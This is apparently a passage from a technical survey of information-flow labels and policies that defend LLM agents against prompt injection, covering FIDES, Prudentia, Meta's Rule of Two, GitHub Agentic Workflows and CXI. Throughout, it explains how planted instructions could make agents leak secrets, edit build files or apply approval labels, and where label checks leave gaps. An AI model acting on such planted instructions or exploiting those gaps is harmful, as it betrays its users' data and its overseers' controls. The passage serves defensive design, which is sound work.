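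The blog post also describes the check on `write_file` in two ways. One passage applies it to the origin of the path and the body, and another to everything the model has read so far. The results differ when the software hides an issue in a variable and the planner copies it into a log. A check on the context would allow the log entry because the context is still trusted, but a check on the body would refuse it because the body comes from a stranger.

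Microsoft's general article on information-flow control describes a looser policy for the GitHub attack, which blocks public posts only when the context is both untrusted and private. Both policies stop the attack, but they differ when a maintainer knowingly wants the agent to publish a private detail. The looser policy allows this from a trusted context, while the sample agent has to ask first.

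### Restricting capabilities in advance

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, published before most of these policies, Willison (2025) advises people who combine tools from different sources never to give one agent all three of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues that an attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into sending out private data. His example is the GitHub MCP server, which gave an agent all three.

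The three conditions correspond to an untrusted label, a secret label and a call to an egress tool. The triage agent has all three capabilities as soon as its developer connects the tools, so Willison's advice applies to every run, whereas a label policy depends only on what the agent has read in the current run. The agent starts at (T,L), and under the "either" policy it can post freely until it has read both a stranger's text and a secret.

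Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the warning into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three in one session should not act on its own. It needs a person's approval or some other reliable check. Applied to the triage agent, the rule leaves three designs:

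| Properties kept | What the owner has to restrict |
|---|---|
| A and B | comments and file changes, which wait for a person's approval |
| A and C | access to private files and sensitive systems |
| B and C | issues from untrusted authors, which the software keeps out of the context |

One of Meta's examples is an internal coding agent with B and C whose software filters every data source by author. This filter resembles the integrity filter in GitHub Agentic Workflows. Another is a travel assistant with A and B, for which Meta suggests allowing web requests only to addresses that came from trusted sources. That restriction has the same purpose as the link ban in FIDES.

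Meta also allows an agent to change its configuration during a session. An agent could start with A and C to search the internet, then permanently lose the ability to communicate when it begins to read internal systems. This works much like a context label that rises to H and blocks every egress tool, except that the developer plans the change in advance, whereas label-tracking software makes it whenever private data enters the context.

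Because the rule counts capabilities, it treats every pair of them alike. Willison (2025) objected in *New prompt injection papers* that untrustworthy inputs combined with the ability to change state can cause harm even without private data. Meta's diagram had marked this pair as safe. The attack on a public repository's build configuration is an example, because it requires a stranger's issue and `write_file` but no private data.

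If a developer applied Meta's rule to the labels of a run, it would refuse a state-changing call only at (U,H) in the decision table. This is the same as using the "either" policy for every tool. This policy works for a public post, where the main danger is a leak. It fails for `write_file` because it lets a stranger change files at (U,L), where the trusted-action rule would refuse the call.

Meta could answer that a build configuration is a sensitive system, so an agent that can change it already has property B. The agent would then have all three properties and need supervision. Meta also presents the rule only as a way to avoid the most severe consequences of prompt injection, and warns that the rule does not cover the agent's own mistakes or misinformation in its answers.

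Restricting capabilities requires no labels, so it works with tools that have none, and an outsider can check it by looking at the list of tools and permissions. But the same restriction applies to every task. Suppose three of twenty new issues require a private file. An agent without access to private files cannot finish those three, and an agent that needs approval for every comment interrupts a person twenty times. With labels and a separate run for each issue, the agent could answer the other seventeen on its own under the permitted-flow rule and would need help with only three.

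Both approaches depend on finding every way data can leave. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, load an image or offer a link for someone to click as one of these ways. A developer who overlooks such a tool will wrongly believe that the agent cannot send data out, or will leave the tool without a confidentiality limit.

A developer can also combine the two approaches. The triage agent needs source code to answer bug reports but doesn't need the project's secrets file, so the agent's owner can withhold that file and use labels to control what happens to the private code.

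## Raising trust and lifting secrecy by exception

Joins only add restrictions, so an agent that follows its labels will sometimes refuse work its owner wants done. A maintainer may have read a stranger's bug report and found it harmless, or Alex's company may have since decided to let Marco see the sales figures. The software cannot work out either fact from the labels, so a person has to make an exception.

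### Changing a label or approving a call

Endorsement is a deliberate change of data's integrity label from untrusted to trusted. Declassification is the equivalent exception for confidentiality labels. Software can record it by changing the label from H (high) to L (low) or by adding people to the set of allowed readers.

Approving a tool call does not change any label. Suppose the policy engine refuses `write_file` because the context is untrusted, and a maintainer approves the request. The agent writes the file, but the context stays untrusted, so the next `write_file` call requires another approval.

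| Exception | What changes | What the person has to judge | What it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | U becomes T | whether the text is safe to act on | every later action that needs the text to be trusted |
| Declassification | H becomes L, or the label gains readers | whether the new readers may have the data | every later message that sends them the data |
| Call approval | no label | whether this action is right, with these arguments | one call |

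### Ten tasks in one email

Kolluri and colleagues built an agent called Prudentia on top of FIDES. Prudentia gives its planner the label of the planner's own context and the policy for each tool. Before revealing a variable's content, the planner is meant to call a planning tool, explain why it needs the content and list the calls it expects to make next. It can then ask the user to endorse the hidden text. If the user agrees, the software marks the text as trusted and shows it to the model, and the context stays trusted.

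In one example, a harmless email labeled untrusted contains a to-do list of ten items, each requiring a call to a tool covered by the trusted-action rule. If the user endorses the email, the agent can carry out all ten items without further approval. Otherwise, reading the email makes the agent's context untrusted, and the user has to approve each of the ten calls separately.

Endorsement generally requires one decision, while call approval requires one for each consequential call that follows. Endorsement therefore saves effort when at least two such calls follow. If only one follows, both methods require one decision, and approval is safer because it permits less. If none follow, endorsement wastes the user's time.

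Prudentia leaves this choice to the planner. In one test, the user wanted a summary of the day's appointments and a password-reset link from an email. The planner noted that it would need no consequential tools after reading the hidden text, so it revealed the text without endorsement and finished without asking the user anything. If it had needed such a tool after all, it would have had to ask for approval later, but no attacker could have gained from the mistake.

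The request for endorsement has to come before the text enters the context. Once the model has read any unendorsed text, the context is untrusted, and endorsing other text cannot change that. When Prudentia's planner goes ahead without endorsement, the software reveals all the variables at once, because hiding the others would no longer avoid any approvals.

Endorsement is convenient because the agent can then act on the endorsed content without asking about each call, but this also makes it dangerous. Suppose an attacker sends Alex an email with nine ordinary tasks and, inside a long tenth item, an instruction to change a supplier's bank details. If Alex skims the email and endorses it, the agent can make the change without asking again. It can also make any other consequential call that the email leads the model to make later in the run. With call approval, the change of bank details would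 have appeared as a separate request.

The mistake can also expose secrets. Prudentia's tools that send data out follow the "either" policy, which permits any disclosure from a trusted context. When Alex endorses the email, he thinks he is answering a question about a to-do list, but he also turns off the check on who may receive the rest of his mail.

People tire of approval requests, though, so reading one email carefully could be safer than answering ten requests without much thought. Kolluri and colleagues count the decisions each design requires but don't measure how well people make them. They assume users approve the calls needed for harmless tasks and stop those that come from an attack.

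An attacker cannot stop Prudentia from prompting the user, because the labels determine when a prompt is required. But the attacker may have written the text that the user reads before answering. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that the prompt show the data's labels and origin, and leave its design to future work.

*The LLMbda Calculus* describes an agent that endorses data without asking a person. Its model writes a program for the task before it reads any outside data, and the program may contain endorsements. If a user asks the agent to find a friend's payment details on the friend's website and send $50, the program can endorse the details found there. An attacker can't add an endorsement to this program, but an attacker who controls the website can still supply the account number.

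### Why Prudentia leaves out declassification

Prudentia could have handled declassification the same way, by asking once and then allowing the data to be shared for the rest of the run. Kolluri and colleagues decided against this because whether private information should be shared often depends heavily on the situation. They argue that approving one call at a time takes the situation into account better than a blanket release does.

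This is sensible because Alex can't decide whether the agent may release the sales figures until he knows who will receive them and when. He may be happy to send them to Marco once the company has cleared Marco, but not to a customer. A request to approve one message shows Alex the recipient and the text, whereas changing the label from H to L would let the agent send the figures to anyone from then on.

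Whether to endorse a text can also depend on the action and the system it affects. A regular contributor's issue may justify correcting a typo but not changing the build configuration. An emailed instruction to delete old accounts may be safe to follow on a test system but disastrous on the live one. Prudentia's endorsement makes the text trusted for every tool, so it cannot express either distinction.

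The two exceptions therefore differ in degree. A person can often tell whether a text contains a harmful instruction by reading it, but can rarely tell who should receive a secret by reading the secret. This difference supports Prudentia's choice for emails that contain only a list of harmless tasks. It is a weaker argument for text that is safe to use for some tools and unsafe for others.

Declassification can also be limited to particular readers. With reader sets, Alex could add only Marco to the readers of the sales figures. If the agent then had to send Marco ten messages about them, Alex would make one decision instead of ten, as in the to-do example. Kolluri and colleagues' argument works well against changing H to L, but not against a release to one named person.

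*Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software underneath an agent, narrows the release further. The permission works once, applies only to a particular agent, destination and piece of data, and becomes invalid if any of the sources or the policy changes. This comes close to approving a single call. The paper cites earlier research that classifies releases by what the software releases, who permits it, where in the program it happens and when. A developer could use the same four criteria to narrow an endorsement, for example by trusting an issue only for `write_file` and only until the run ends.

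### Accepting a restricted answer

Another approach is to limit what untrusted text can say. An agent may need only a yes or no from a stranger's email, and one word gives an attacker little room for instructions. Costa and colleagues build this into the labels of FIDES by adding a data type. Costa and colleagues order the types by how much information they can carry:

bool ⊑ enum["a", "b", "c"] ⊑ string

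A bool is a yes-or-no value, an enum is a choice from a fixed list, and a string is free text. The full label is a pair (ℓ, μ), where ℓ is the usual pair of integrity and confidentiality labels and μ is the type. A yes-or-no answer drawn from a stranger's public text has the label ((U,L), bool), while a free-text answer has ((U,L), string). A policy can let the yes-or-no answer, but not the free text, influence a consequential call. The software enforces the type through constrained decoding, which prevents the quarantined model from producing output of any other type.

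In their example, a user asks the agent to read the top three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting:

1. The planner fetches the emails, which FIDES stores in a variable.
2. It asks the quarantined model whether they contain a meeting request, and permits only a yes or no.
3. It reveals this answer to itself with `inspect`.
4. If the answer is yes, it asks the quarantined model to extract the details of the event into a new variable.
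5. It calls the calendar tool with that variable.

Strictly speaking, the context is untrusted after the third step because an attacker may have determined the answer. A policy that accepts untrusted Boolean values still permits the calendar call.

A join works on each half of the combined label separately, so if the user's own request counted as a string, its join with the answer would be ((U,L), string), and the policy would refuse the call. Trusted messages therefore need the lowest type, so that the type measures only how much information untrusted sources could convey.

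An attacker who controls an answer with *n* options controls at most log₂ *n* bits, or 1 bit for a yes or no and about 1.6 bits for a choice of three. In the meeting example, the yes-or-no answer determines only whether the agent creates an event. The event's details come from the email and can contain any text. A planted instruction could make the quarantined model list the attacker as a participant and copy another email into the description. A policy that treats the decision as trusted and then applies the "either" rule would permit this leak. Checking the participants separately would prevent it, but the user would then have to approve many honest requests.

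The number of bits in an answer also does not measure how much harm a wrong answer could cause. The answer to "Has the security team approved this release?" is a single bit, but a false yes could lead to the release of unsafe software.

An attacker who controls the answers to *k* questions, each with *n* options, controls up to *k* log₂ *n* bits. If strangers wrote all twenty issues and the agent asks one yes-or-no question about each, they control up to 20 bits, or about a million patterns of answers. The type label does not record this total, because bool ⊔ bool = bool.

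How much this matters depends on which questions the planner chooses. Twenty answers to "does this issue report a failed build?" can only change how the agent sorts twenty issues. But if a planner asked for a text one letter at a time, the answers could spell out an instruction.

Small leaks of secrets add up in the same way. *The LLMbda Calculus* gives an example in CaMeL, whose security checks run inside an ordinary retry loop that no label tracks. Whether a check blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so the outcome can reveal one bit. A program that keeps retrying can extract the whole secret, which would take 128 answers for a 128-bit key. Developers who accept restricted answers could therefore count the bits revealed in each run and ask a person once the total passes a limit.

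Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of their experiments because most of the tasks did not need it, so their results do not show how safe or useful it is. *The LLMbda Calculus* also objects that a reviewer can't tell from a given run whether a restricted value was a harmless exception or a real leak. The paper's language requires an explicit `endorse` command, which a reviewer can find in the program. In the paper's example, a quarantined model sorts an email into one of a few categories, and the agent uses the category as the subject line of its reply. The email tool requires a trusted subject line, so the program matches the model's answer to an entry in a fixed list before endorsing it. An attacker can still cause the model to pick the wrong category but cannot write the subject line.

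### How maintainers endorse content on GitHub

In GitHub Agentic Workflows, the software hides any item below the workflow's minimum integrity level. GitHub Next describes several ways for maintainers to raise an outsider's item to "approved", the same level as a collaborator's:

- A list of trusted users raises everything that those people write. This suits a contractor whom GitHub classes as an outside contributor.
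- An approval label raises one issue or pull request (a proposed change to the code). This is a tag that people can see on GitHub, such as "human-reviewed".
- A reaction, such as a thumbs-up, raises one issue, pull request or comment.

Maintainers can also lower an item's level. GitHub's reference documentation describes refusal labels, which reduce an item to "none", and a list of blocked users, whose content no agent may see. Reactions affect an item's level only if the workflow's owner turns this feature on. By default, a thumbs-up or a heart endorses the item, and a thumbs-down or a confused face lowers it to "none". A reaction counts only if the person who adds it has at least "approved" status, or a different minimum set by the owner.

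These settings can conflict, so GitHub applies them in a fixed order. The software starts from the level that follows from the author's role, whether the code has been merged and whether the repository is private. It then uses the first rule that matches:

1. If the author is blocked, the item is blocked.
2. If the item has a refusal label, its level is "none".
3. If the author is on the trusted list, its level is at least "approved".
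4. If it has an approval label, its level is at least "approved".
5. Otherwise, it keeps its original level.

This list does not include reactions. In GitHub Next's version of the order, an endorsing reaction has the same effect as an approval label, while a disapproving reaction overrides every endorsement, and only a block overrides that. An issue from a new user therefore fares as follows when the workflow's minimum is "approved":

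| Marks on the issue or its author | Resulting level | Can the agent read it? |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | no |
| approval label | approved | yes |
| approval label and refusal label | none | no |
| thumbs-up and thumbs-down from maintainers | none | no |
| approval label, but the author is blocked | blocked | no |

When maintainers disagree, the more cautious decision applies. A maintainer can correct a colleague's mistaken endorsement with one click, but this does not undo anything an agent has already done.

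These endorsements apply to an author or an item, and none of the rules depends on whether the text has changed. Someone who opens a GitHub issue can edit it later, so an attacker could submit a harmless report, wait for the approval label and then add a malicious instruction. Tying the endorsement to one version of the text, as *Agent libOS* does for the release of secrets, would prevent this.

Maintainers can also endorse content by accident, since many people use a thumbs-up or a heart to thank someone for a report without checking the text for instructions to an agent. GitHub Next acknowledges that an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can write comments that count as approved. The same attacker could also endorse other people's content.

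Approval labels are also risky if an agent can apply them. One of GitHub Next's sample approval labels is "triaged", which a triage agent might naturally apply when labeling new issues. If that agent can read strangers' issues, an instruction planted in one could make it apply the label, and other agents would then treat the issue as approved. Only people, or agents that read nothing below "approved", should be able to apply such labels.

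### How one exception can undermine the other

Endorsement weakens robust declassification, because endorsed data counts as trusted and may therefore influence the release of a secret. *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2021) notes that earlier definitions of robust declassification ruled out endorsement altogether. Its definition permits some endorsements but does not cover programs that endorse a value an attacker may have influenced and then declassify it.

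*Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) adds a matching limit on endorsement. An endorsement must be transparent, meaning that the people who may have written the data were also able to read it. Without this limit, someone can contribute data that depends on a secret they cannot see.

One example is a sealed-bid auction. Alice sends a secret bid to an auctioneer. Bob cannot read it, but the rules let him submit a bid that the software computes from hers, such as "Alice's bid plus 1". The auctioneer endorses both bids and then reveals them, and Bob wins by the smallest possible margin. Robust declassification does not prevent this, because both bids are trusted by the time the auctioneer reveals them. The mistake came earlier, when the auctioneer endorsed a bid that could contain information hidden from Bob.

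The word "nonmalleable" comes from cryptography. An encryption scheme is malleable if an attacker can turn one encrypted message into another with a related meaning, as Bob does with Alice's bid.

The two limits have the same mathematical form. Let run(*s*, *a*) be what happens when the secret is *s* and the attacker supplies *a*. Write ≈ᴾ if two runs look the same to someone who sees only public data, and ≈ᵀ if they have the same trusted data. Leaving aside some special cases, the limits are

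- robust declassification: if run(*s*₁, *a*₁) ≈ᴾ run(*s*₂, *a*₁), then run(*s*₁, *a*₂) ≈ᴾ run(*s*₂, *a*₂)
- transparent endorsement: if run(*s*₁, *a*₁) ≈ᵀ run(*s*₁, *a*₂), then run(*s*₂, *a*₁) ≈ᵀ run(*s*₂, *a*₂)

Robust declassification means that if one attack fails to distinguish two secrets, no other attack can distinguish them. Transparent endorsement means that if the attacker's choice makes no difference to trusted data under one secret, it makes none under any other. Nonmalleable information flow combines the two limits in a form that still works when a program both declassifies and endorses data. Cecchetti and colleagues prove that their programming language enforces it.

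On the four-point lattice, the result is a simple rule:

| Starting label | Endorse | Declassify |
|---|---|---|
| (U,L) | allowed, gives (T,L) | not needed |
| (T,H) | not needed | allowed, gives (T,L) |
| (U,H) | refused | refused |

Data that is both untrusted and secret must keep both labels. Otherwise, a program could endorse it to (T,H), trusted and secret, and then declassify it to (T,L), trusted and public, and each step would look acceptable on its own.

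For an agent, this rule is too strict if labels have only two levels. A customer's email to a private mailbox is labeled (U,H), so nobody could endorse it, even though the customer knows everything in it. Reader sets avoid this problem. If *A* is the set of untrusted people who may have written the data and *S* is the set of people allowed to read it, an endorsement is transparent when *A* ⊆ *S*.

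Suppose Alex's software treats both Priya and Marco as untrusted. Marco's email has *A* = {Marco} and *S* = {Alex, Marco}, so Alex may endorse it. A quarantined model's summary of both emails has *A* = {Priya, Marco} and *S* = {Alex}, so it fails the test. Marco could have planted an instruction to include Priya's figures in a task such as "send Marco the following numbers". If Alex endorsed the summary, the agent could treat this task as trusted, and the "either" policy would let it send Marco the figures.

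Prudentia's endorsement depends only on the user's answer, so it would permit this. Adding the test would not require banning such endorsements. The software could warn Alex that the summary contains information its authors were not allowed to see, and ask him to endorse the two emails separately instead.

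## What each label guarantees and what it leaves open

Even when nobody makes an exception, the confidentiality check protects less well than the integrity check. The integrity check can keep a stranger's text from affecting which consequential calls the agent makes. The confidentiality check keeps the agent from copying a secret to outsiders, but the secret can still affect which calls outsiders see, and they can learn something from those calls.

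In the May 2025 version of the FIDES paper, Costa and colleagues claimed explicit secrecy, a weaker guarantee than noninterference, for confidentiality. They wrote that label tracking can also enforce integrity, but formally defined only the confidentiality guarantee. In their September 2025 revision, they kept explicit secrecy for confidentiality and claimed noninterference for integrity.

### Noninterference and explicit secrecy

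Noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced in 1982, compares two runs that start with the same public data and different secrets. It holds if someone who sees only public data sees the same thing in both. For integrity, the two runs start with the same trusted data and different text from strangers, and the agent must make the same consequential calls in both.

A run satisfies explicit secrecy if the same steps would have produced the same public data with a different secret. This means that no step copied the secret into the public data. The definition does not cover what an observer can infer about the secret from which steps the agent took.

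Write *d*₁ ≈ᴸ *d*₂ if two states of the agent's data contain the same public data. Let *g*₁ be the function that describes what the run starting from *d*₁ does to the data, and *g*₂ the same for *d*₂. Then, whenever *d*₁ ≈ᴸ *d*₂,

- noninterference requires *g*₁(*d*₁) ≈ᴸ *g*₂(*d*₂)
- explicit secrecy requires *g*₁(*d*₁) ≈ᴸ *g*₁(*d*₂)

The first line is the standard definition of noninterference, written in the same notation as the second. The second line is the condition in the May version, which must hold at every point in the run. They differ only in that noninterference allows a different run from each starting state.

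The formula in the May version is looser than the description in words, because *g*₁ keeps each call's arguments from the first run. Suppose an agent reads a password from a private file and posts it as a comment. If the file had held a different password, *g*₁ would still post the old one, so the public data would be the same and the condition would hold. Taken literally, the formula catches only a tool that itself copies secret data to a public place. To match the description, the arguments would have to be recomputed from the changed file. The software is stricter than the formula, because the comment inherits the secret label from the context and the permitted-flow rule blocks it.

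Costa and colleagues also assume that the model always gives the same response to the same input. Real models usually choose their words partly at random, so a fair comparison requires two runs with the same random choices.

### Why the integrity guarantee is stronger

The trusted-action rule checks the label of the decision to make a call, while the permitted-flow rule checks only the label of the data the call sends.

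To see what this does for integrity, take two runs of the triage agent that differ only in the text of a stranger's issue, which FIDES has stored in a variable:

1. While the text stays in the variable, the planner receives the same messages in both runs, so it makes the same calls.
2. If the planner opens the variable, it does so in both runs, because nothing it saw earlier was different.
3. From then on, the context is untrusted in both runs, and the rule refuses every consequential call.

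The agent therefore makes the same consequential calls no matter what the stranger wrote. The stranger can still affect any argument that the policy allows to be untrusted, such as the text of a log entry.

The argument holds only if refusals are final. If a refusal leads to an approval request, the stranger's text can affect what the agent asks for, and the outcome depends on the person who answers. An exception for yes-or-no answers also slightly weakens the guarantee.

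The integrity guarantee covers only a single run. Suppose a policy treats adding a warning to a shared log as harmless, and a planted instruction persuades the agent not to add one. The log keeps its trusted label because nobody has written to it. An agent that reads the log the next day will trust it, even though the planted instruction kept the warning out.

The same three steps would work for secrets if, once a secret had entered the context, the software refused every call that outsiders can observe. But the permitted-flow rule allows any call that sends only public data, even if a secret led the agent to make it.

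### A call that reveals one bit

For example, an agent has a tool `ring()` that takes no arguments and changes a public flag from 0 to 1. The agent reads a secret number *s* and calls `ring()` only if *s* is greater than 100.

| | *s* = 120 | *s* = 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Call the agent makes | `ring()` | none |
| Flag after the run | 1 | 0 |
| Flag if the agent calls `ring()` regardless | 1 | 1 |
| Flag if the agent makes no call regardless | 0 | 0 |

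Noninterference fails because the two values in the second row differ. Explicit secrecy holds because the values match within the third row and within the fourth. Yet anyone who knows when the agent rings and looks at the flag learns whether *s* exceeds 100. The permitted-flow rule has nothing to check, because the call sends no data.

Costa and colleagues also define explicit secrecy in terms of an observer's knowledge, which is the set of starting states that fit what the observer has seen. Explicit secrecy means that the effects of a fixed series of steps never shrink this set. In the example, an observer who also considers whether the agent rang can shrink it by ruling out either every figure up to 100 or every figure above 100.

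One bit may be all an outsider wants, such as whether a company has missed its sales target. An agent can also reveal more by repeating the test with other thresholds. Ten comparisons can identify any whole number from 0 to 1,023 if the observer can match each call to its comparison.

Variables make a larger leak possible. When the planner passes a variable to a tool, FIDES uses the label stored with the variable, which doesn't reflect what the planner had read when it chose the variable. An agent that has read a secret can therefore send one of eight stored public texts. Each text passes the check, but the choice can reveal up to three bits of the secret.

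This also weakens the "either" policy, which is meant to refuse a public post once the context is both untrusted and secret. A planted instruction could tell the agent which public text to send for each secret, and the message would pass the permitted-flow rule. Requiring messages to pass both rules would stop whoever planted the instruction from setting up such a code, though the agent's ordinary behaviour could still reveal information about the secret.

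### What it would cost to close the gap

A developer could apply the confidentiality check to the decision as well. In the notation of Kolluri and colleagues, the limit on the decision would be π_f = (⊤, *R*), where *R* is the set of people who can observe the call. The software would then refuse `ring()` whenever *s* was in the context, whether *s* was 120 or 80, so the absence of a call would reveal nothing about the value of *s*.

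Under noninterference, an agent that has read a secret could make no call that outsiders can observe, so Costa and colleagues rejected it for confidentiality. They defend explicit secrecy as a practical compromise also used in other systems, such as web browsers and TaintDroid, which tracks private data on Android phones.

How much the stricter rule would block depends on the planner. With the simple planner, everything the model writes after reading a secret is already labeled secret, so the rule would block few additional calls except those without arguments. With FIDES, it would also block calls that send stored public text. Suppose the triage agent reads a private file to understand a failed build and then tries to post a standard reply that the maintainers wrote for the public. The stricter rule would block the reply because the choice of reply might reveal something about the file.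 The agent could avoid this by keeping the file in a variable or by making its public calls first, but only if it doesn't need the file to decide which calls to make.

The integrity rule imposes the same kind of restriction, since an agent that has read a stranger's text can make no consequential call. Accepting this restriction for integrity but not for secrecy makes sense when a stranger could trigger a bank transfer and an outsider could learn only one bit. It makes less sense when that bit is the secret. In that case, a developer could apply the stricter secrecy limit to a few tools.

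Language-Based Agent Control, by Zhou and colleagues, goes further towards noninterference. The agent acts by writing Haskell programs, which run only if they pass the language's type checks. If the language enforces a property for every program that passes, the property holds for the whole system, including the developer's own code, such as the kind of retry loop through which CaMeL can leak secrets.

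For information flow, Zhou and colleagues reuse the LIO library, which compares each destination with a label for everything the program has read so far. This gives the agent the stronger protection, but if the developer declares `ring()` as a write to a public destination, LIO also blocks that call after the program has read *s*, even though the call sends no data.

### Text that misleads without changing an action

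A stranger can also do harm without changing which calls the agent makes. For example, the planted text that told Costa and colleagues' agent to recommend a particular place violated neither guarantee.

Costa and colleagues reply that the text still has an untrusted label, which an application can display or use to block the text. A policy could also accept text only from trusted sources, but they expect this would make the agent much less useful. In one of their example runs, the agent books a hotel in Paris, and its final answer contains a variable name where the review summary should go. The software could insert the summary without showing it to the model. That protects the planner, but the user would still read a summary that the reviewers may have manipulated.

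Marking such text helps only if the user treats it with more suspicion. If Alex believes a distorted summary and tells the agent to pay an invoice, his message starts at (T,L) and the payment complies with the trusted-action rule, because the labels do not record that a stranger persuaded him.

Misleading text can reach other software too. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes CXI, a check that runs just before a tool call takes effect. CXI lets an agent quote a stranger's text as evidence, for example by copying a line from an error log into a comment. If another agent reads the comment later, CXI treats the text as untrusted again. If a bot runs commands that appear in comments, CXI no longer treats the comment as harmless data, and the call needs authorisation for what the bot will do. CXI does not cover people who read the comment.

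### Separate authority for the call, its fields and its effect

CXI also divides the integrity check into smaller parts. A call needs three kinds of authorisation:

- for each protected field, such as the tool, the file path or the recipient
- for the effect of any text that the tool will act on, such as a change to a program or a database command
- for making the call at all, including when, in what order and how often

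All three have to refer to the same exact record of the proposed action. Let W be text that an attacker may have written, X a protected field and D a value that trusted code has checked and released for that one field. The rule for fields is

W ↛ X unless W → D → X

For example, an error log may contain the path of the file that caused a build to fail. Once trusted code has checked the path, the agent can use it as the `path` argument of `write_file`. Text in the log still can't determine which tool the agent calls, mark the change as approved or cause a second write. The agent can use the permission to make the call only once, and only for the recorded action.

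Santos-Grueiro treats a choice as untrusted if untrusted text influenced it, even if none of that text was copied into the call. For example, a tool's name may come from a trusted list, but the choice of that tool counts as untrusted if a stranger's text led the model to pick it. The one-bit example is the confidentiality version of this, since the secret affected the choice of call without appearing in it.

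Santos-Grueiro claims a narrower property for CXI than noninterference. CXI guarantees that a call runs only with matching authorisation. The software must separately keep a complete record of what influenced each field and the call itself, and Santos-Grueiro does not claim noninterference inside the language model. FIDES does not need such a detailed record because it assumes that everything in the context influenced the whole response, which is cruder but easier to defend. CXI addresses only integrity, so it does not stop secrets from leaking through the choice of calls.

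### What the guarantees assume

All these guarantees depend on correct labels. In FIDES, the label of a tool's result has to cover everything the tool might read, including data it didn't read this time. If a developer leaves out one source, the label can be too low, and every later check will rely on it. Costa and colleagues say that software can often take labels from the data or infer them from context. They also suggest that a system might relabel a document from untrusted to trusted after a prompt-injection detector passes it, but warn that relying on detectors can weaken the guarantee. An attacker who gets past the detector would then have text labeled trusted in the context.

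The guarantees also depend on trustworthy tools. Santos-Grueiro assumes that the tools, the approval records and the software that runs the agent can be trusted, and intends CXI to work alongside sandboxes and ordinary access controls. Zhou and colleagues have to trust the programming language. Standard Haskell has a few loopholes, such as the function `unsafePerformIO`, that let a program act on the outside world without this showing in its type. They therefore restrict agents to Safe Haskell, a version of the language that excludes these functions.

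FIDES treats the user's messages as trusted by default, so a dishonest employee can cause harm without a prompt injection. If they ask the agent to delete files, the trusted-action rule will allow it. Ordinary access control has to limit what each employee's agent can reach.

Costa and colleagues leave timing and the size of network messages outside their model. If the triage agent takes longer to answer whenever it consults a large private file, an outsider can learn from the delay that it did so. They offer no remedy for this, and present explicit secrecy as protection against direct copying.

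The model can still make mistakes even if every label is correct and every tool behaves as it should. Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* gives the rule of thumb that a model's mistake can make the agent do anything a user's prompt can.

A permitted call can still be wrong. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, an agent compiles a list of references, and type checks ensure that every entry comes from DBLP, a database of computer science papers, so the agent cannot invent one. But if the user asks for the earliest paper on a subject, the agent can pick the wrong one and the program will still pass the checks, because the entry is from DBLP. Stricter types can limit the damage. Zhou and colleagues also describe a calculator agent that may return only a whole number. If someone asks it to delete all the files on the server and then compute a factorial,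 the checks reject any program that tries to delete the files, although the agent may still get the factorial wrong.

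## Labels in Microsoft's and GitHub's agent software

Microsoft and GitHub have built separate integrity and confidentiality labels into five pieces of software. In mid-2026, label support was still experimental, optional or in preview in each of them, and they differed in how they used the labels.

| Software | Status | Labels it tracks | What it checks | When a check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
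| Security module of Agent Framework | experimental | trusted or untrusted; public, private or user identity | tools for which the developer sets a limit | blocks the call or asks a person |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | experimental, behind a flag | one label pair for the whole context | some tools of GitHub's MCP server | shows the user a dialog |
| GitHub's MCP server | optional | trusted or untrusted; public or private | nothing | not applicable |
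| Microsoft's labeling gateway | open-source prototype | whatever its configuration defines, including reader lists | tools with a policy, when the client asks | returns "deny" or "ask" to the client |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | public preview | sets of integrity and secrecy tags | integrity, and apparently secrecy since July | removes items of too low integrity and logs them |

### Programs that check and programs that only label

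Microsoft released the Agent Framework module on 20 May 2026, in version 1.3.0 of the toolkit's core package. By default, a call that breaks a limit returns an error and the tool does not run. Developers can instead have the software request approval, showing the tool's name and the label that caused the refusal. They can also use a dry-run mode, which tracks labels but blocks nothing. Microsoft recommends this mode in its documentation for measuring how many legitimate calls the limits would block. In June the module worked only in Python, but Microsoft had promised a .NET version.

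The module hides untrusted results in variables unless the developer turns this off. The developer has to connect a second model to serve as the quarantined model. Without one, the software returns only placeholder text.

The module lets a developer declare a fixed integrity label for everything a tool returns, which overrides the labels of the tool's inputs. Declaring "untrusted" is safe, but if a tool that stores notes and reads them back is declared "trusted", a stranger's text could come back labeled as trusted.

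Microsoft is also considering ways to stop one issue from making the rest of a run untrusted. One idea in its release post is to let labels decay when the software compacts the context. A summary can still contain a stranger's account number or instruction, so the software would need a reason to relax the summary's label other than that a model has rewritten the text.

GitHub Copilot CLI is a coding agent that runs in a terminal. When a user turns on the `FIDES_IFC` flag, the agent keeps one context label, updates it after each tool result and attaches it to every call. It enforces policies only for selected tools of GitHub's MCP server and does not yet support other MCP servers. Coding agents can usually also run shell commands, which can upload files without using a GitHub tool. Microsoft does not list shell commands among the tools the flag covers, so the flag may not stop leaks through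 them.

GitHub's MCP server can supply the labels for these checks. It adds them to its results if the client, the agent software connecting to the server, sends the header `X-MCP-Features: ifc_labels`. The server does not refuse anything based on the labels, so sending the header has no effect on security if the client ignores them.

Most MCP servers have no labels. For these, Microsoft published an open-source gateway that sits between the client and the server. For each tool, a developer has to describe the structure of its results, write a Python function that computes the results' labels from the arguments' labels, and write or choose a policy. Microsoft has done this for some tools in Work IQ, its MCP servers for workplace mail and chat. The gateway can evaluate the policies, but the client has to request the evaluation and act on the answer.

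### How labels travel over MCP

MCP lets clients and servers attach extra information to a message in the `_meta` field. Microsoft's prototypes use this field for labels in both tool call requests and their results. Each entry consists of a label and a path written in JSONPath, a standard notation for pointing to one part of a structured message. The path `$` refers to the whole message, and `$.arguments.content` refers to a single argument.

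A label applies to everything inside the part it names, except anything that has its own label. A part without its own label takes on the labels of what it contains.

Microsoft's example of the product announcement in Teams, a call to `SendMessageToChannel`, shows the format. The call has four arguments but only two explicit labels:

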